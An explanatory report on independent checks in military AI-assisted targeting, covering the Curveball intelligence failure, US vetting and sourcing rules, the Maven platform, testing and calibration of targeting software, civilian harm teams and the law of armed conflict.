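The staff who followed the white Toyota in Kabul all day missed a child whom a newcomer to the case might have seen. Intelligence agencies and armed forces divide the work to try to ensure that someone takes a fresh look. The people who gather a report don't decide alone what it means, and the people who nominate a target don't confirm it alone. This protects civilians only if the second person could reach a different answer from the first. A platform that shows everyone the same label can remove that possibility, even if the work is still formally divided.

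### What the division should prevent

The drone crew that films the road and the unit that intercepts the phone collect the information on the nine vehicles. Analysts judge whose phone it is and what the trucks are carrying. Other officers then decide whether the column belongs on the target list and whether to attack it.

Collectors have a stake in their sources. A unit that has spent a year recruiting an informer has good reason to want to believe him, whereas an analyst who reads reports from many such units loses little by doubting any one report.

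An analyst who sees the whole file may also notice when reports that seem to confirm each other all derive from one original, like the intercept that became three database entries. The unit that made the intercept would see only that two other organisations seemed to agree with it.

A classification error is worse when the software that made it is also used to check it. Suppose software labels some trucks as launchers, and an officer asks for confirmation. A colleague runs the same software on the next minute of the same video and gets the same label. The file now records a detection and a confirmation, although nobody has checked whether the software mistook luggage on the roofs for part of a launcher.

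### Curveball

The American intelligence on Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion shows how such a division can fail. In 2005, the WMD Commission traced many of the errors about biological weapons to an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. He told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile laboratories. The service was German, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, and it wouldn't let the Americans question him directly. It passed his statements to the Defense Intelligence Agency's (DIA) human intelligence branch, which had sent almost 100 reports to other agencies by September 2001.

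In October 2002, the agencies' joint estimate stated that Iraq had biological weapons. Its claim about mobile production relied mainly on Curveball. Investigators found no mobile biological weapons laboratories after the invasion. In May 2004, the CIA withdrew Curveball's reporting as fabricated.

The duties were formally divided among one service that questioned the source, another that distributed the reports, and analysts elsewhere who judged them. But DIA's collectors regarded themselves as a mere "conduit" and thought analysts were responsible for validating the source. Analysts could check whether his story was consistent and technically plausible, and they judged it credible even after a second foreign service told the CIA in April 2002 that his reports contained several inconsistencies. Collectors were responsible for checking whether he had the access he claimed, but they didn't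 attempt it. The Centcom staff who expected Maven to flag stale data seem to have similarly assumed that the software would do the checking.

Analysts also thought that three other sources, with one report each, had confirmed Curveball's account. One later recanted. Another was a known fabricator about whom DIA had issued a warning in May 2002. DIA never recalled his report, so analysts began using it again in July, and it went into the October estimate.

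Satellite images also contradicted Curveball, showing a wall across the path he said the mobile laboratories used. Analysts dismissed this evidence, partly because they thought Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them. Analysts can't use images to check a source if they can explain away any contrary image as deception.

In 2003, coalition forces found two trailers in Iraq. Curveball looked at photographs of them and identified parts similar to those he had described, and the CIA cited the trailers as evidence of a weapons programme. The trailers were almost certainly built to make hydrogen. They should have been used to test his story, but he had helped to interpret them. The error also spread to other subjects. In a passage of the commission's report quoted by the Los Angeles Times, one analyst said that much of the confidence about chemical weapons "was built on" the confidence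 about biological ones.

The collectors had a stake in Curveball's reliability. When CIA staff raised the concern in February 2003 that nobody had vetted him, a DIA division chief wrote that he was "shocked" by the suggestion that the source might be unreliable. The CIA's own analysts were also attached to him, and the commission concluded that they had resisted warnings because he supported what they already assumed. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) highlights the commission's account of two CIA analysts who lost their positions for "causing waves" after they questioned him. Moving a judgement to another office gives little protection if its staff also want the source to be right.

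### The rules for analysis and sources

In 2004, Congress ordered the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, to make someone responsible for the objectivity of finished analysis, as ODNI's *Objectivity* explains. The resulting rules, ICD 203, are in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, including the age of the information, to keep what a source reported apart from their own assumptions and judgements, and to consider other explanations. An independent official, the analytic ombuds, handles complaints about bias or political pressure, but analysts normally have to try their own agency's procedures first.

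ICD 203 also distinguishes likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is how probable something is, and each term for it has a set range, so "likely" means 55% to 80%. Confidence is how strong the basis for the judgement is. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An operator who sees "military convoy, 90%" on a screen can't tell whether the number is a likelihood or a confidence level.

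A companion ODNI directive, ICD 206 (*Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*), addresses circular reporting, in which repetitions of a report are mistaken for independent confirmation of it. Under the directive, analysts should cite the most original usable source instead of a later summary. If all three database entries about the convoy cited the same intercept, a reader could see that they came from one piece of evidence. ODNI also strongly encourages, but does not require, analysts to state which sources meaningfully corroborate one another.

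The sourcing rules have gaps that matter for targeting. They cover only the types of product each agency designates, so a database entry may fall outside them. In a crisis or an urgent military operation, an agency can issue an analysis first and add its sources up to 30 days later. At the average strike rate of the war in Iran, American forces would hit about 10,000 targets in that time. Neither directive mentions scores produced by software.

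### Which targeting steps are mandatory

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) sets out a separate procedure for targets in detail. The table combines that procedure with the 2018 doctrine and what officials told Bloomberg about civilian harm teams.

| Step | Who carries it out | Can a commander skip it? |
|---|---|---|
| Quality review of the nomination | Reviewers for the command | No |
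| Vetting | Intelligence agencies | Yes |
| Validation | An authorised officer, with legal advice | No |
| Civilian harm review | Specialists in civilian protection | Yes |

The quality review mainly checks that the target folder is complete and meets the standards. The officer who validates the target usually assumes that the folder describes it correctly. Staff who prepare a folder on a building must check that they have described the building accurately, but they are also developing the case for the target. Vetting is therefore the main outside check on the description's accuracy, and it is optional. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, but The Decoder still describes vetting as optional.

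The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in 2016 that the importance of vetting "cannot be overstated", and advised commanders not to skip it. Their 2018 doctrine reserved vetting for riskier targets, which is a reasonable way to use scarce staff, but commanders have to identify those targets from the same records that vetting would check. Those records listed the school at Minab as a naval facility, so it may not have looked risky.

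When a command asks for vetting, it sends the folder to the CIA, DIA, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles imagery, and the National Security Agency, which handles intercepts. Each agency uses its own kind of intelligence to vote on whether the folder describes the target accurately. It can concur, concur with comments, disagree and give reasons, or abstain. An agency with no intelligence on the target abstains and must state why. If an agency doesn't reply, the command can't record this as an abstention and must tell the officer who validates the target, which makes it harder to mistake silence for agreement.

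The vetting procedure sets no minimum number of agencies that must concur. DIA has a vote and keeps the main target database. If it concurs because of an old entry in that database and the other three agencies abstain, the commander will receive a completed vetting with no objections and no independent confirmation. Under the 2018 doctrine, the agencies' replies clarify the risk but don't restrict the commander's authority to attack, so even four objections would not block a strike.

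The 2016 standards also guard against old records. Each command sets a limit on the age of the intelligence behind its targets. When the intelligence on a target passes that limit, staff must notify the officer responsible for validation, and the target comes off the list until it has been vetted and validated again. In deliberate planning, staff must also review target images at least every five years. The images reportedly used for Minab were seven years old, but this doesn't prove that anyone broke the rule. After a review, staff add a new date to the image and keep the original production date, so an old image can be formally up to date.

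Only authorised users can change the controlled records in the database, and others must submit a request. This protects the records from careless edits, but an analyst who sees a new wall around a building may be unable to correct the entry directly. The analyst who noticed the changes at Minab wrote a remark in another tool, and it is unclear whether anyone also submitted a request.

### A test of independence

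To find out whether two checks are independent, a headquarters can ask whether the second would also fail if the first were wrong. More exactly, the second check is independent if it misses no larger a share of the errors that got past the first than of errors in general.

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10% of wrong entries. (The numbers in this section's worked examples are invented.) If they work independently, 1% of wrong entries get past both. If the second reviewer accepts the first one's conclusion half the time, 5.5% get past both. If the second always accepts it, 10% get past both, the same as with one reviewer.

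Adding reviewers doesn't catch more errors if they all rely on the first reviewer's judgment. Suppose each reviewer, working alone, misses one in ten wrong entries. Six independent reviewers would let through one in a million wrong entries, but if five of them rely on the first, a file with six signatures still lets through one in ten.

The next table applies the question to a site like the one in Minab, where the error is an old military label in the database.

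| Second check | What it draws on | Would it still fail if the label were wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review of the target folder | The database label | Yes |
| Search of the no-strike list | The same database | Yes, unless someone entered the school separately |
| New look at recent images by someone who hasn't seen the label | Satellite images | Probably not |
| Search of maps and business listings | Public records | Probably not |

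Some targeting experts have proposed automatically comparing target records with services such as Google Maps and referring any mismatch to a person. A mismatch would give that person a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't settle what a building is, since public maps also contain errors.

A check must be accurate as well as independent. A coin toss is independent of the database, but it would reject half the correct entries and accept half the wrong ones.

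### When every reviewer sees the same screen

Before a headquarters bought a fused platform, one analyst might have watched the video of the convoy, another might have listened to the intercepted call, and a targeting officer might have phoned them both. A lawyer and a commander would then have questioned the targeting officer. Any of these conversations might have revealed that the trucks carried luggage or that the caller was asking about a relative.

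On the new platform, a model labels the trucks, fusion software links the phone to one of them, and a scoring rule ranks the column first. The same five people still have to approve the entry, in the same order, but each now opens a page headed "military convoy". If none of them checks the evidence for that heading, the classification rests on the model's label alone, even though the organisation chart still shows collection, analysis and approval as separate steps.

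Maven Smart System could have this effect. Officials told Bloomberg that it sits between the first intelligence inputs and the later stages of review, according to the Los Angeles Times. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026) says the United States uses Maven to "host, manage and even automate" its targeting workflows. Reviewers can still open the original video, and having all the feeds in one place could make that quicker. The published accounts don't show how often they do so.

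Software can also end up checking itself. The function that Palantir added to Maven after the Minab strike searches for reasons to disqualify a target and for inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work said that it had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, and software can check hundreds of entries without the lapses in attention that affect people. But it is an independent check only if it uses independent data. If it compares a record with new images or public maps, it could find that a former barracks is now a school. If it uses only the records already in the platform, those records may match because they all come from one old entry. It also couldn't have found the 2019 remark, which was in a tool it wasn't connected to.

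Palantir also has some stake in the result, as a collector does, because it built both the platform and the checking function. An outside team that knew which entries were wrong could measure how many of them the function catches.

### The price of separation

Checks by separate organisations take time. Vetting normally takes up to ten working days, or 48 hours if the command can justify an urgent request, and the standards recommend about 20 targets per session. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war in Iran, and vetting them at that rate would have taken over 50 sessions. Tollast and colleagues cite a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day, which would require 150 daily sessions. Armies that want to work at this pace will either skip this kind of check or need a faster one.

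Even 48 hours is far too long for the nine vehicles. If they were launchers, they could fire and leave within minutes, and troops might die while the agencies voted. A headquarters may only have time to have a second person watch the video without seeing the label. This check is much weaker than having four agencies with their own sources, but it could still pass the test of independence if the error was in the label.

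Separating these jobs also divides knowledge among the people who do them. The 9/11 Commission criticised a "need-to-know" culture in which agencies protected information and nobody faced punishment for failing to share it. It recommended incentives for sharing and a network that spanned agencies.

Curveball also supports this argument. By early 2001, the CIA was receiving messages that the foreign service handling him considered him "out of control" and couldn't find him. Its own weapons analysts saw these messages, but analysts at other agencies didn't. The unlinked note about the school in Minab also didn't reach everyone who needed it. In both cases, somebody had already recorded a doubt, and better sharing would have helped more than another layer of review.

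### Sharing data while judging separately

The two commissions seem to conflict, since one case calls for more checks between organisations and the other for fewer barriers. The usual reply is that data and judgements need different treatment. Everyone who works on a target can see all the reports, images and warnings, as long as they write down their own conclusions before seeing anyone else's. The WMD Commission favoured this open access to data, and objected even to the word "sharing" because it implies that the agency that collects information owns it.

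Sharing reports can cause a problem if their origin gets lost. The 9/11 Commission proposed separating a report's data from its sources and methods as soon as someone writes it, so that more people could read the contents without putting an informer at risk. But an analyst who receives three reports with no sources attached can't tell whether they come from three informers or one.

ICD 206 offers a partial solution by allowing an agency to leave an unclassified identifier in a citation when it removes the secret details. If all three reports cite the same original by its identifier, readers can see that the reports share a source without learning who it is. A fused platform could carry these identifiers through every step and count each original once, but only if the people who write the summaries record them.

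Independent judgement cannot correct errors in the source material, however. Suppose 5% of intercepts are false, and anyone who relies on a false one reaches the wrong conclusion. Each analyst also misreads 20% of the genuine ones. A single analyst will be wrong 24% of the time. If three analysts read the same intercept separately and go with the majority, they will be wrong about 15% of the time, and nine analysts about 7%. Adding more analysts cannot bring the error rate below 5%, because they all read the same false intercepts.

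Having several people judge the same evidence separately therefore guards against misreading it, but not against a bad source. To catch a fabricator like Curveball, or an outdated label in a database, at least one of the people checking needs evidence that the others didn't use.

### Civilian harm teams

Specialists on civilian harm teams can provide such evidence because they ask who lives, works or studies at a site, while targeting officers ask what attacking it would do to the enemy. According to NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), these teams help confirm that targets are military and draw up no-strike lists. They also tell commanders where many civilians are present and suggest smaller or more precise weapons.

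In 2019, after a series of deadly strikes in Iraq and Afghanistan, Congress passed a law ordering the Pentagon to reduce civilian casualties. The Biden administration built up the teams doing this work after the Kabul strike, and in 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth began to dismantle most of them. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he had cut their staff by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20, and that Centcom's team had gone from 10 people to 1. An American official had told NPR in March that Centcom had only one such specialist left.

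The reduction may be slightly smaller than these figures indicate. The same official said military commands were using their own budgets to pay analysts for work that the Pentagon had once planned centrally. But an analyst whose job depends on a commander's budget may find it harder to tell that commander that a target is a school.

Review by a civilian harm team had become routine before the war in Iran, although it was never mandatory. The team never examined the Minab site, and officials involved in the inquiry were not sure that a review would have flagged a problem. The team could have repeated the old label if it had started from the target database, but making its own map of civilian life around the base would have given it a good chance of finding the school, which was in public business listings.

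NPR reports that the attack also hit a public health clinic at the same base, and that a wall had separated the clinic from the military area since about 2024. Local media covered the clinic's opening in 2025. The analyst's 2019 remark and the seven-year-old images could not have shown the clinic, but someone who searched the local news for civilian buildings might have found it.

Even a full team of ten couldn't have examined everything, and would have had to choose which sites to examine first, perhaps those with the oldest records or the most houses nearby. If a careful review takes half an hour, reviewing 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, which is just over six working days for ten people or more than 12 weeks for one person.

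Staff numbers were only part of the reason nobody from the team looked at Minab. Officials told Bloomberg that the team had also been deliberately left out of planning and operations. Centcom could therefore have kept all ten specialists and still not sent them the file on the school.

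## Testing and design checks on the ranking

Civilian harm specialists can review only the files that reach them, but a check built into targeting software can run on every entry. Each check catches some errors and misses others, and a headquarters that doesn't know which ones it misses may trust it too much. Armed forces have published very little about how well such checks work, so the case for several of them rests on reasoning and arithmetic. (The numbers in this section's worked examples are invented.)

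### Establishing military status before ranking

For the convoy, the most useful gate, or condition for entering the ranking, would require good evidence that the vehicles are military before the software calculates their importance.

Such a gate keeps the families off the list, so no set of weights can rank them as targets, even when the bug swaps the weights for vehicle count and weapon type. The bug still disturbs the order of the real targets and might put the rocket launchers below a column of army supply trucks.

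If the gate relies on the software's label, it doesn't stop trucks mislabelled as launchers, because launchers are military by definition. It has to use evidence that doesn't depend on the label, such as an intercept, a record of where the vehicles set off, or the opinion of an analyst who watched the video without seeing the label.

Suppose three sensors examine 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers and the rest are civilian. Each sensor flags 90% of the launchers and 5% of the civilian vehicles, and the gate admits only vehicles that all three flag. If the sensors' errors are independent, about 73 launchers and one civilian vehicle pass. If two of the sensors repeat the first one's results, 90 launchers and 495 civilian vehicles pass. In both cases, the screen shows "three of three sources" for every vehicle that passes.

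The strict gate also excludes 27 real launchers, and a commander under rocket fire will want to loosen it. Admitting vehicles with any two flags would let in 97 launchers but also 72 civilian vehicles, even with independent sensors. Officers reportedly lowered Lavender's threshold on days when they ran short of targets, so it matters who may change a gate and whether the software records the change.

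### An "unknown" answer and a date for every field

A gate works better if the software can answer "unknown" instead of choosing between military and civilian. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 vehicles and gets 800 right. Its designers then let it abstain on the 300 it is least sure of, including 150 it had mislabeled. It now labels 700 vehicles and gets 650 right, so its accuracy rises from 80% to 93%. Anyone who quotes the 93% should also mention the 300 vehicles that a person now has to examine.

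Abstention catches blurred images and many unfamiliar objects. It misses the 50 remaining errors. The software was fairly confident about those, and analysts are less likely to question them. The later steps also have to treat "unknown" sensibly. The Indian aircraft simulation treated an aircraft of completely unknown type as a medium threat. If the convoy's vehicles are classed as "unknown", they should stay off the list and the video should go to an analyst.

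Showing the source and date of every field helps reviewers spot old records and repeated reports. If the entry for the school at Minab had given the year someone last confirmed the label "naval facility", reviewers could have seen that the label was older than the images beside it.

Software can also use the date to operate the gate. If a type of building has a 10% chance each year of passing to civilian use, a gate that requires 90% certainty needs a new observation after one year. The software can then change the building's status to "unknown" without waiting for someone to become suspicious. This works only with the date of the observation, since the last edit may be much more recent. A date check doesn't catch new mistakes, because a false label that a classifier gave the trucks this morning has a correct source and a recent date.

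### Testing the weights

A stability test checks whether the order changes when the weights vary. Officers can judge only roughly how much each feature matters, so an order that depends on the exact weights deserves little trust. The table applies the test to the convoy and the two rocket launchers. The last column shows how far every weight must move, each in the direction that reduces the higher-ranked target's lead, before the order reverses.

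| Case | First place | Change in weights that reverses the order |
|---|---|---|
| All data and weights correct | Launchers | 43% |
| Vehicle count and weapon type exchange weights | Convoy | 16% |
| Trucks labelled as launchers | Convoy | 1.4% |
| Trucks labelled as launchers and matched to the launchers' radio signal | Convoy | None |

The test would flag the mislabelled trucks, but only because the two scores are so close. It would flag the exchanged weights if it varied each weight by 20%, but not if it varied each by only 10%.

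In the last case, the convoy equals or beats the launchers on every feature, so no positive weights can put the launchers first. The ranking is therefore most stable in the case with the most false data. A stable order shows that the exact weights matter little, but the data may still be wrong.

Testers should also vary the data. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, told members of Congress in September 2026 that small changes in inputs can lead statistical AI to produce very different outputs. For the convoy, a tester could darken the video slightly, move the phone's position within its margin of error, or leave out one source. If a language model ranked the targets, the tester could reword the request and check whether the same targets come first.

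The best way to catch exchanged weights is to review every change to the weights or the code. A second person approves the change, and the software reruns an old list and shows which entries moved. A few test entries with hand-calculated scores would expose the bug even sooner, because the convoy would score 0.570 instead of the expected 0.370. A hand-calculated example would probably also have exposed the faulty threat ranking by Sahni and Das, which passed a more general check.

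Reviewing changes doesn't catch weights that were wrong from the start. It may also miss an update by an outside supplier, unless the headquarters regularly reruns its test entries. Probasco and colleagues advise commanders to make any deployment of decision support software reversible. To do this for a scoring rule, staff would need to keep the previous version ready to use.

### Test cases with known civilian objects

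Testers can run the software on examples of buses, ambulances, farm trailers and columns of families, and count how many it marks as military. This measures the error that endangers civilian convoys, which an overall accuracy score can hide, but it takes many cases. If the software makes no mistakes on 300 civilian columns, testers can say with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 1%. To show a rate below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 columns without a mistake. Even then, a test on city buses gives little information about how the software will classify tractors pulling trailers full of people.

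Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argues that American tests neglect aid workers and the protected red cross, red crescent and red crystal emblems. The Pentagon does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise humanitarian staff, and the emblems appear to be either missing from the training data or treated as background. Yet aid organisations can look a lot like armed forces because they drive armoured vehicles in organised convoys, keep supplies in secure compounds, use plenty of communications equipment and regularly contact armed groups to arrange safe movement.

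The article proposes pass-or-fail tests in which an algorithm must not recommend a strike when a protected emblem is present. Before using a system, commanders would also have to confirm that it had been validated for local aid groups and civilian conditions. The claim about training data is an inference, because the data are secret. The article also suggests that software may have matched the water containers in the Kabul strike to an old car-bomb pattern, but acknowledges that outsiders can't know how the military selected the target. The tests would be useful even if both points were wrong, because they would show whether a system recognises the emblems.

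An emblem test would catch a system that mistakes a marked ambulance for a troop carrier. It wouldn't help the nine vehicles, which carry no emblem. A system could also pass the test with daylight video and fail it with radar, which generally doesn't show painted symbols.

All of these tests need people to run them. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, reports that the Pentagon has sharply reduced its efforts to test major weapons systems.

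### Calibration in the place of use

Confidence scores that were accurate on a test range may be wrong on the road where the army now uses the software. To check them, staff take a sample of local detections, establish by other means what each object was, and compare the results with the scores. If 60 out of 100 detections scored at 90% turn out to be right, operators can read "90%" as roughly 60%, with a margin of about ten points either way. Staff have to repeat the check after snowfall, a move to a new area or a sudden increase in civilian traffic.

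The hardest part of testing is establishing what each object actually was. Before a war, nobody can inspect vehicles in enemy territory up close, so staff may have to test on similar terrain elsewhere. Probasco and colleagues recommend testing under different operating conditions and frequent, if not continuous, certification of the units that use a system.

Probasco and colleagues set three broader conditions for safe use: a well-defined scope, training data that support the system's conclusions, and operators who understand its output. They are wary of language models sold as an all-purpose "battle buddy", because operators will use such a system for tasks it hasn't been tested on. They also recommend qualification exams for operators and an AI safety officer in each unit. These measures come from analysis, and the paper reports no trials of them.

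They advise giving operators a statement about past cases rather than a flat prediction, which would be easy to do. An operator who reads "of 200 past columns that looked like this, 120 were military" is more likely to wonder about the other 80 than one who reads "military convoy, 90%".

Calibration catches inflated confidence, but it does nothing about weighting errors, because it tests the labels and not the order.

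### Judging before seeing the score

In a blind review, the analyst judges the evidence before seeing the software's label, score or rank, so none of these can anchor the analyst's judgment. The software shows the raw video under a neutral title such as "nine vehicles" and records the analyst's answer before it reveals its own. If the two answers differ, the entry stays off the list until another person has looked at the video.

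If every video in the queue comes from the target list, the analyst already knows that the software flagged the vehicles as suspicious. Mixing in videos of ordinary traffic would remove that clue. Some of these videos could show vehicle columns that staff know to be civilian, which would also reveal how often each analyst misidentifies them.

Reviewing all 40 entries at two minutes each takes 80 minutes, and adding an equal number of ordinary videos doubles the time. A headquarters might limit blind review to the 15 entries above the cut line, which would take an hour with the extra videos.

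Blind review catches a false label if the truth is visible. It can't catch one if a canvas cover hides the passengers, or if the error comes from a phone match that the analyst never sees. It also doesn't catch weighting errors, because the analyst judges what the vehicles are and not how important they are.

### Searches and alerts for civilians

Palantir offers an automated check for civilians near a target, called the Collateral Concern Check Framework. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, it searches for places such as schools, hospitals and housing within a user-chosen distance of a proposed target. The search always includes the global no-strike list, and the user chooses any other data to search and how often to run the check.

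The no-strike list can be out of date, so Palantir sees potential in adding phone locations, recent photographs and social media posts. A related application uses AI to look for signs of civilians in this kind of material, and a user confirms or rejects each finding. The description comes largely from Palantir's engineers and includes no figures for how many civilians the tools detect or miss.

The search finds a school beside a barracks only if the school is listed, and it misses families on a road because they don't appear in any register of buildings. An empty result means only that the chosen data contained nothing within the chosen distance. The search also doesn't test whether the target itself is military.

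That limit is serious, according to *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), a report for the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation. In about half the incidents the centre analysed, the US military had attacked civilians it mistook for a target. The military had assumed that civilians in Afghanistan died because they were near valid targets. A wider search for schools wouldn't have corrected those misidentifications, but a gate based on independent evidence might have.

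Lewis and Ilachinski propose four kinds of automatic alert:

- An alert when more people enter the target area, since operators who concentrate on the target may miss them.
- An alert when new images differ from those behind the estimate of civilian harm, for example because more vehicles are parked at a building.
- An alert when the vehicle on the screen is no longer the one that the operators were following.
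- An alert when a protected symbol is visible, although the symbol alone doesn't prove that a site is protected.

The vehicle alert could catch errors such as software linking a phone to the wrong minibus. The alert for changed images might not have saved the school at Minab. The images staff reportedly used already showed the playground, so newer ones would have looked much the same. The software would have needed an image from before the conversion to detect the change.

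These were proposals in 2022, though Lewis and Ilachinski note that Australian forces had run field experiments with symbol recognition. False alarms are a likely problem, because an alert for every pedestrian on a busy street would go off constantly and staff would soon ignore it.

The re-review function that Palantir added to Maven after the Minab strike seems to be broader, since it also looks for reasons to disqualify the target itself. The only public evidence that it works is an unnamed person's remark, in the Los Angeles Times, that it had already caught some anomalies. Without the total number of anomalies, this is weak evidence, because the remark would be true even if the function had found only five of 100 wrong entries in a database.

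The function could also make people less careful. Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale data even before Palantir added the function, and they now have more reason to. It would help if the screen distinguished "checked against images from last week, nothing found" from "not checked".

### Logs and error rates

To calculate an error rate, armed forces need to know how many targets the software helped to select and how many of those were wrong. They may have neither count, since Centcom could not say whether Maven had assisted the strike at al-Qaim. A useful log would record the software version, the data it used, the score and rank shown on the screen, whether anyone opened the evidence, and what they decided.

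The log must also include the targets that staff rejected. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets. Staff reject 400 and strike the other 600, and investigators later find that 30 of those struck were civilian, an error rate of 5%. If 200 of the rejected targets were civilian too, the software was wrong about 230 of its 1,000 proposals, or 23%, and staff caught 200 of those errors. A headquarters that logged only strikes would see the 5%, might credit it to the software, and could cut back the review that was keeping the rate low.

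In Afghanistan, international forces kept such records in a spreadsheet, with the date, place, unit and type of operation for each incident. Analysts used it to calculate the share of strikes that harmed civilians. In January 2011, they saw this share rising for several types of operation and warned the headquarters, which changed its practices. The rates then fell. Lewis and Ilachinski are describing their own organisation's work here, and a rate that has just risen may fall partly by chance, but the analysts needed the spreadsheet to notice the rise.

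The Pentagon has since let some of this capacity lapse. Military Times reports that a May 2026 review by the Pentagon's inspector general found that funding for a civilian harm data platform had ended and a senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told members of Congress that the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to wrongful targeting of civilians. Chapa added that investigators may struggle to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation, which is a reason to record its inputs at the time.

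Proposals to improve the records differ mainly in who would see them. Probasco and colleagues want routine logs and at least some public reports of incidents so that other forces can learn from them. Just Security calls on Congress to make the Pentagon disclose which targeting algorithms played a part in any civilian harm, even if they served only as decision support. A Senate committee has approved text that would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Near misses are especially useful because they are probably more common than fatal errors. If an analyst removes the convoy from the list at the last minute, developers can learn why it was there without anyone having died.

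Secrecy may keep even good records from the people who could use them. In October 2026, advisers to Defense Secretary Hegseth told staff they intended to withhold the Minab report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Draft House and Senate defence bills contained language to force its release.

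### Checks when time is short

The main objection to these checks is that they take time, and delay can also lead to deaths. David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that restrictive rules once made American forces pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. In 2015, planners told him that approving a target in Syria could take more than 45 days. He calls software that searches for civilians very useful, but says it doesn't apply to a war with China, in which forces might have tens of thousands of targets a day and the most valuable ones would be far from civilians.

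A school was among the many targets on the opening day of the war in Iran, which is a partial answer to him. But that school was at a fixed site that had been in the database for years, so staff could have checked it long before the war. Staff can also do much of the work for the other checks in advance.

| Check | Work before an operation | Work on each entry |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | Decide what evidence it requires and who may loosen it | Almost none, if the evidence is on file |
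| Source and date | Record both, and look again at old sites | Almost none |
| Stability test | Decide how far to vary the weights | Almost none |
| Known civilian cases and calibration | Nearly all of it | None, until conditions change |
| No-strike search | Update the lists and map civilian sites | Time to examine any match |
| Blind review | Train analysts and prepare test videos | A few minutes |

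War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that human oversight can't continue in its present form at machine speed, and that allied governments should agree now on which judgements must remain human. The point about speed seems right for blind review, which is slow because a person has to look at evidence. It applies much less to a gate or a stability test, which software can run in well under a second.

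Even in combat, aircrews sometimes have time to look again. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew who saw two people digging in a road that troops often used, as if to bury a bomb. The crew did not have to attack at once, so they moved to another angle and saw that the two were children. In 2010, the F-16 pilot Houston Cantwell saw an American convoy come under fire in an Afghan town. The fire was doing little damage, and he and his wingman held back their bombs for fear of killing civilians. A gunship with more suitable weapons destroyed the firing positions 15 minutes later.

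Some urgent targets can also be identified as military by their attacks. If radar traces a rocket back to a launcher, the launch is strong evidence of the launcher's military status, so it can pass the gate without delay. A commander could decide in advance that when time runs out, staff may skip the remaining status checks only for objects that someone has seen attacking. The nine vehicles, whose status depends on a label and a phone match, would then stay off the list until someone had looked at the video.

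## What the law requires before a listed target is attacked

A commander who skips a check because time is short is making a legal decision as well as a practical one. The law of armed conflict requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. No treaty turns that duty into a percentage, so a score can inform the decision but can't settle it. These rules apply whatever software helped to choose the target. Governments have written further policy for autonomous weapons, but much of it doesn't cover software that only recommends. (The numbers in this section's worked examples are invented.)

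### The duties in Additional Protocol I

The main legal text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The table shows how four of its duties apply to the nine vehicles.

| Duty | Articles | Question about the convoy |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | 48 and 52(2) | Are the vehicles, and the people in them, military? |
| Verification | 57(2)(a)(i) | Has the headquarters done everything feasible to find out? |
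| Presumption of civilian status | 50(1) and 52(3) | If doubt remains, is the headquarters treating them as civilian? |
| Proportionality | 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) | If they are military, would the expected harm to civilians be excessive? |

Article 52(2) sets a two-part test for objects. The object must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and attacking it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A building that was a barracks eight years ago doesn't pass unless it still has a military role. A priority score bears mainly on the second part, because it measures how much an attack would achieve, so the convoy could rank first and still fail the first part.

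The presumption of civilian status has separate rules for people and objects. Under Article 50, a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52(3) covers objects that normally have a civilian purpose, such as houses and schools. A minibus probably qualifies and an unmarked truck is less clear, but Article 50 applies to the passengers in either vehicle.

Proportionality limits the harm to civilians that a commander may accept when attacking a military target, so it offers little protection against misclassification. If the software has labelled the families at the target as soldiers, the estimate of civilian deaths is zero and the attack easily passes the proportionality test. Just Security makes the same point about Minab, where an officer who believed the school was an empty military building could have expected almost no civilian harm.

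### States outside the treaty

Neither the United States nor Israel is a party to the protocol, but customary law, which is general practice that states accept as law, still binds them. Wolf thinks the duty to verify targets is probably customary in both international and civil wars. Just Security writes that states also widely recognise the definition of a military objective, the duty to take precautions and proportionality as customary.

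The presumption is more contentious. Earlier editions of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained one. Since a revision in July 2023, the manual has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. This brings American policy close to the treaty, but leaves room for disagreement about how much doubt rules out an attack. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the rule on people applied only in cases of substantial doubt. Two allied officers could therefore see the same 80% confidence score and disagree about whether they had to hold fire.

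Views also differ on honest mistakes. On the stricter view, the target must actually be military, so an attack on the families violates the principle of distinction even if everyone involved was careful. The United States adds a good-faith test, under which a reasonable belief based on the information available at the time is enough. But an officer who had an hour to watch the convoy and didn't look at the video would struggle to show that the belief was reasonable.

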